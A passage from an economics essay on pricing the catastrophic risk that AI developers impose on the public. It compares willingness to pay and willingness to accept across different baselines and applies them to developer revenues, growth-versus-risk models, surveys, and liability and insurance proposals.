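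It seems better to deal with resentment separately from each person's WTA. People agree much more about which companies behaved worst than about how much those companies should pay for it. A court could ask a jury to rate the company's conduct on a scale with a fixed maximum, and a legislature could set the payment for each rating in advance. Everyone exposed would then receive the same amount for the wrong, in addition to compensation for the risk. The legislature's figures would be somewhat arbitrary, but they would not depend on who was angriest or who wrote down the largest number.

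## Applying the measures to a public exposed to AI risk

Even if the price excludes outrage, how much risk a developer has to pay for still depends on the baseline. Suppose three companies are building advanced AI. One could measure the risk from any one of them against a world without advanced AI, against today's world, or against a world in which that company stopped and the other two continued. The baseline determines how much of the risk the company has to answer for and whether WTA or WTP is the right price for it.

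### Three starting points

Suppose the three companies together give every American a 10 in a million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. Because they copy each other's work and compete for the same customers, the chance would fall only to 9 in a million if one of them stopped. With a VSL of $10 million, people would pay $10 each to remove a one-in-a-million risk. Their WTA for the same risk would be about $33, at the average ratio of WTA to WTP of 3.28 that Tunçel and Hammitt found across all kinds of goods.

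If the baseline is a world without advanced AI, the whole risk makes the public worse off, so WTA applies to all of it. Together, the companies owe each person $328, or about $109 per company.

If today's risk is the starting point, companies owe nothing for the 10 in a million that already exists. They would owe $33 per person for each additional one in a million. Reducing risk below today's level would count as an improvement, valued at people's WTP of $10 per person for each one in a million removed.

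Each company has added one in a million to the risk, compared with a world in which it alone stopped, and so owes $33 a head. The three together pay $98, and nobody pays the other $230, although the companies create all of the risk. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals could even argue that it makes people safer and that they should pay it, because its customers would switch to more dangerous products if it stopped.

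This kind of argument has a familiar problem. If two people set fire to a house at the same moment, and either fire would have destroyed it, each can truthfully say that the house would have burned down anyway. Yet few people would conclude that neither owes the owner anything.

The rivals might also behave differently if one company stopped. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated race made unsafe choices because they were falling behind. If companies react the same way, a leader that races ahead makes its rivals more dangerous and should be charged for some of the risk they create.

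A regulator could avoid leaving the $230 unpaid by charging for the total risk and dividing the bill among the companies, perhaps in proportion to the computing power each one uses. This takes a world without advanced AI as the starting point, which seems the best description of what people had a claim to, since they never sold or gave away their safety from AI. However, nobody can observe that world, and it would have dangers that AI might have reduced, such as pandemics.

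### A risk that people get used to

Using today's risk as the starting point suits developers because that starting point changes over time. Once people come to regard a new risk as normal, as with the contaminated spring, removing it is valued at only their WTP. For a one-in-a-million risk to 340 million Americans, that is $3.4 billion, whereas their WTA before they got used to the risk would have been about $11 billion.

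Some evidence suggests that Americans already live with the idea that AI is dangerous. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk moved them least in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them.

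Neither result shows that people accept the risk. Someone may rank AI low because she thinks politicians can do nothing about it, or because she answered a strange question without really believing her answer. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also suggests that people avoid thinking about death, which is different from accepting it.

Many people had not heard about the danger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, after millions of people discovered that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, sometimes far higher. These people can hardly have regarded the risk as normal before they knew about it, so their reference point was presumably a world without it, even though AI companies had been working for years.

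If compensation followed people's reference points, a developer would owe more to someone who found out last week than to someone who has worried for ten years and become resigned. The developer would also save money by telling the public just enough for them to get used to the risk gradually. A legislature could prevent this by fixing the reference point in law, for example as the level of risk before a certain date, so that the entitlement would not change as people's feelings did.

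### The bill for small and large risks

The table shows what developers would owe the 340 million people in the United States for four levels of risk, with no advanced AI as the starting point. The WTP figures assume a VSL of $10 million. The WTA columns use two ratios, the average of 3.28 and 8.2, from dividing the New Zealand medians for road safety. Neither ratio comes from a study of AI, so these columns are only illustrative.

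| Risk of death per person | Expected deaths | WTP per head | Total at WTP | Total at a ratio of 3.28 | Total at a ratio of 8.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 million | 11 | $0.33 | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 1 in a million | 340 | $10 | $3.4 billion | $11 billion | $28 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | $1,000 | $340 billion | $1.1 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| 1% | 3.4 million | $100,000 | $34 trillion | No ratio applied | No ratio applied |

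The smallest risk in the table is the chance of dying on a commercial flight, taken from Noetel (2026), *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. Noetel also reports a survey of 933 Australians, in which 94 per cent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

The two largest specialist developers could afford to pay for the smaller risks. Anthropic's filing with the American securities regulator gives its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) as $81 billion as of 31 October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Paying for a one-in-a-million risk would take about 2 per cent of the combined $151 billion at WTP, 7 per cent if WTA is 3.28 times WTP, and 18 per cent if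 it is 8.2 times WTP. A 2 per cent charge would be modest, but an 18 per cent charge might change which products the companies release.

Their combined revenue would cover a risk of up to 44 in a million at WTP, but only 14 in a million at the lower ratio and 5 in a million at the higher one. If the true risk is 20 in a million, the companies could pay what people would give to remove it, but not what people would require to accept it.

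These limits are generous, because companies need most of their revenue for other things. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. But revenue is growing very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put the two companies' combined revenue at $105 billion in August, about three months before it reached $151 billion. The bills are also for a single exposure, and would be owed again each year if the same risk recurred annually.

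The two companies' revenue could not plausibly grow enough to cover the $34 trillion bill for a 1 per cent risk, which is about 225 years of their current revenue and more than the United States produces in a year. Google also develops leading models and has other large businesses, but no company has trillions of dollars to pay out. The table also leaves out the rest of the world. The risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone would fall on about 24 times as many people, and at the same VSL their WTP to avoid even a one-in-a-million risk would be around $80 billion.

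The choice between WTP and WTA therefore matters most for small risks, where it can determine whether a developer can pay and stay in business. For large risks, WTA may be several times WTP or infinite, as in the earlier worked example, but the gap makes little practical difference because the developer could not pay either amount.

### What reducing the risk is worth

The best-known attempt to put a money value on AI risk, Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), uses WTP. It multiplies a VSL of $10 million by a 1 per cent risk of death to get a WTP of $100,000 a person. That is more than US annual output per person, about $85,000, but people would be protecting the rest of their lives, perhaps 40 years or more, and could spread the payment over 10 or 20 years. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), Jones again asks how much society would "pay" to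 avoid such a risk.

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the risk completely. How much to spend depends on how far the money would reduce it. If s is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value. If the risk is 1 per cent and remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent. People should then spend a little under 2 per cent of their income.

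The full model gives much larger amounts. In its main version, safety work could remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable portion. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was tiny or spending reduced it too little.

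Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks what the public should give up to make it safer. Because he starts from a world with the risk in it, WTP is the natural measure. Someone who starts from a world without the risk could object that safety work repairs a loss and should be valued at people's WTA. One of Jones's variations shows roughly how much difference this would make. To allow for a future generation, he triples the value of what people stand to lose, and the best spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. A WTA/WTP ratio of 3 would have the same effect in the model. Spending rises less than threefold because each further dollar removes less risk than the one before.

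It also matters who pays for the safety work. Taxpayers who spent 29.5 per cent of GDP on this basis would be spending more than they thought it was worth, whereas developers would be repairing damage they had done. In practice, both kinds of spending are hard to separate from slower development. Lashkari points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how quickly companies can develop AI.

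### How much risk growth could buy

A developer might say that the public receives growth, cures and cheaper goods in return for the risk, which is compensation in kind. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) reverses the WTA question by fixing what people receive and calculating the largest risk they would accept in return.

In the paper's simple model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. One more year of AI is therefore worth having, because it adds 10 per cent to consumption, while the expected loss of life is equivalent to 6 per cent of a year's consumption. As people get richer they value their lives more, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

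How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to her welfare however rich she is. People should then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a 1 in 3 risk of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption can raise welfare only up to a limit, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the chance of extinction is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, the loss in the first year is 12 per cent and the gain is 10 per cent, so they should not start, whatever γ is.

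In a second model, the risk occurs once, when society adopts the technology. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and life expectancy is 100 years. "Longer lives" means that AI also doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
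| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The 7.1 per cent is the risk of death above which WTA becomes infinite, meaning that no amount of consumption would be enough compensation. With γ at 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of the most welfare that consumption can bring, so unlimited wealth could compensate for at most a 1 in 7 risk. Ordinary growth would provide half of the remaining gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 1 in 14. Longer lives raise the limit because people then receive more of what they are risking.

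Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do a similar calculation and get much lower limits. With 30 per cent growth and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the largest acceptable risk is 45 per cent when their equivalent of γ is 1, 0.28 per cent when it is 1.5, and about 1 in 87,000 when it is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028 per cent, but their table implies 0.28.)

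Most of the difference between their results and Jones's comes from the value of life. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would stop being worth living. When γ is 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones. Jones's limits are therefore the ones consistent with a VSL of $10 million.

Both papers probably overstate how much risk people would accept. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, but notes that many people disagree. Growiec and Prettner offer a reason to disagree, which is that a population can recover from individual deaths because others can have children, but it can't recover from extinction. If people mind a risk of extinction more than an equal risk to their own lives alone, the VSL is also too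 low for the bills calculated above, because it is derived from individual risks.

### People who gain little

All these limits assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If a developer wants to subtract benefits from what it owes, it has to show that the people bearing the risk receive them. The table applies Jones's second model, with γ at 2, to individuals who gain different amounts from AI.

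| What the person gets from AI | Largest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| Consumption growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | 4.9% |
| Consumption growth rises from 2% to 3% a year | 1.5% |
| Life expectancy doubles, no extra growth | 26% |
| Nothing | 0% |

Suppose the risk is 4 per cent. Someone whose consumption grows at 10 per cent a year is better off than she would have been without AI, and a developer could reasonably say it owes her nothing. Someone whose consumption growth rises only to 3 per cent would need to consume 75 per cent more every year for the rest of her life to be as well off as she would have been without AI. Someone who gains nothing would need to consume more than twice as much. Averaging the three would hide these losses by letting one person's gain offset another's danger, as Hansson's first, rejected rule would have allowed.

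Jones notes that people with low incomes should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. In the same model, someone with half the average consumption would accept a 10 per cent risk in return for 10 per cent growth, and someone with twice the average would accept only a 2.4 per cent risk. But this is a reason for poor people to bear the risk only if the growth reaches them. If it goes mostly to shareholders, poor people bear the same risk for little of the gain.

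Subtracting a person's own benefits from the compensation she is owed is easier to justify, since a medicine that saves her life makes her better off. Three adjustments seem necessary, though. First, she has already paid for some of the benefits, so only their value to her above the price should count. Second, many benefits will come too late for someone who is 85, and those should not count for her. Third, a developer has to use the same baseline for risks and benefits. If it says that its rivals would have created most of the risk anyway, it must accept that they would have created most of the benefits too.

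Even a complete account of this kind would only show that she is no worse off. She still has not consented, and the people who decide may view the risk very differently from her. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide for everybody, and think these people's careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk.

### What people say they would accept

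The Australian survey asked about a trade much like the ones in Jones's models. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. With γ at 2, Jones's second model implies that raising life expectancy from 100 to 120 years would by itself justify a risk of almost 9 per cent. That is more than eight times the risk that half of the respondents refused, and counting the value of a stable climate would widen the gap.

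Some respondents may mind a shared catastrophe more than a personal risk. Others may have refused on principle or doubted that the benefits would come. Only 23 per cent of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and people who distrust those companies have good reason to reject the deal.

Four out of five respondents also said they would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority supported even 50-year delays. This is a form of WTP measured in time instead of money. A ratio can't be calculated from these answers and the refusals, because the two questions involve different changes in risk and different payments.

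No survey appears to have measured both WTP and WTA for AI risk, in money or in anything else. Researchers could measure both in years. They could ask some people how many years they would wait for advanced AI if that cut the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and ask others how many years sooner it would have to arrive for them to accept a rise from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. They could also vary the starting point, telling some people that nobody has yet created the risk, others that it already exists, and others that foreign companies will go ahead whatever their own country does. If the answers differed greatly between these groups, the starting point would matter as much for AI as the theory suggests.

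### What existing proposals assume

Most proposals for making AI developers pay aim to deter them and leave open which measure sets the amount. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil starts from the problem that a company cannot pay for a catastrophe after it has happened. According to the summary in Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), he proposes that courts impose punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm of a kind that tends to accompany uninsurable risks. Judges and juries would estimate how closely the two are linked.

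Suppose a system causes $10 million of damage, and a jury finds that releasing it also created a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in the United States. The expected harm from that chance is 340 deaths. The court could add $3.4 billion to the damages if it valued those deaths at WTP, or $28 billion if it used the New Zealand ratio for WTA. A court that borrowed the VSL from federal agencies would be using WTP, probably without discussing the alternative. If the award went to the plaintiffs, as damages usually do, the accident victims would receive all of it, although everyone in the country had borne the one-in-a-million risk.

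Trout objects that punitive damages of this kind would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout adds that harms that reliably signal a catastrophic risk could be hard to find, that the courts' estimates would be rough, and that a company might decide that spending on good lawyers was a better investment than spending on safety.

He would charge developers in advance. Every company that trained a model above a certain size would have to join a government insurance scheme and pay a fee for each training run, based on the chance and severity of various disasters. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the chances. The scheme would pay experts more when their answers were more common than the group had predicted, which rewards honesty if most of the others are honest too. A government agency would estimate the "disutility" of each disaster.

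That estimate depends on an unstated choice between WTP and WTA. If the fee were based on WTP, a company would go ahead with a training run that imposed a one-in-a-million risk whenever the run was worth more than $10 per person to the company. Basing the fee on WTA would raise that threshold to $33, at the average ratio of WTA to WTP.

The baseline for measuring the risk is also unclear. In Trout's sample question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is, within some period, for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. An expert who thinks that rivals would soon train a similar model could give either the full chance of disaster or only the amount this training run adds. In the example of the three companies, the fee would cover a third of the total risk under the first answer and a tenth under the second.

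Neither proposal pays people for bearing a risk. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers compensation schemes for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents as models for AI, but these don't pay for bearing a risk either, since they pay people after they have been harmed. Trout observes that neither governments nor companies could pay after an extinction. He would spend the fees on AI programmes in the public interest, including safety research that developers help to choose. The people exposed would benefit if the research succeeded, but they would receive no money for the risk they had already borne.
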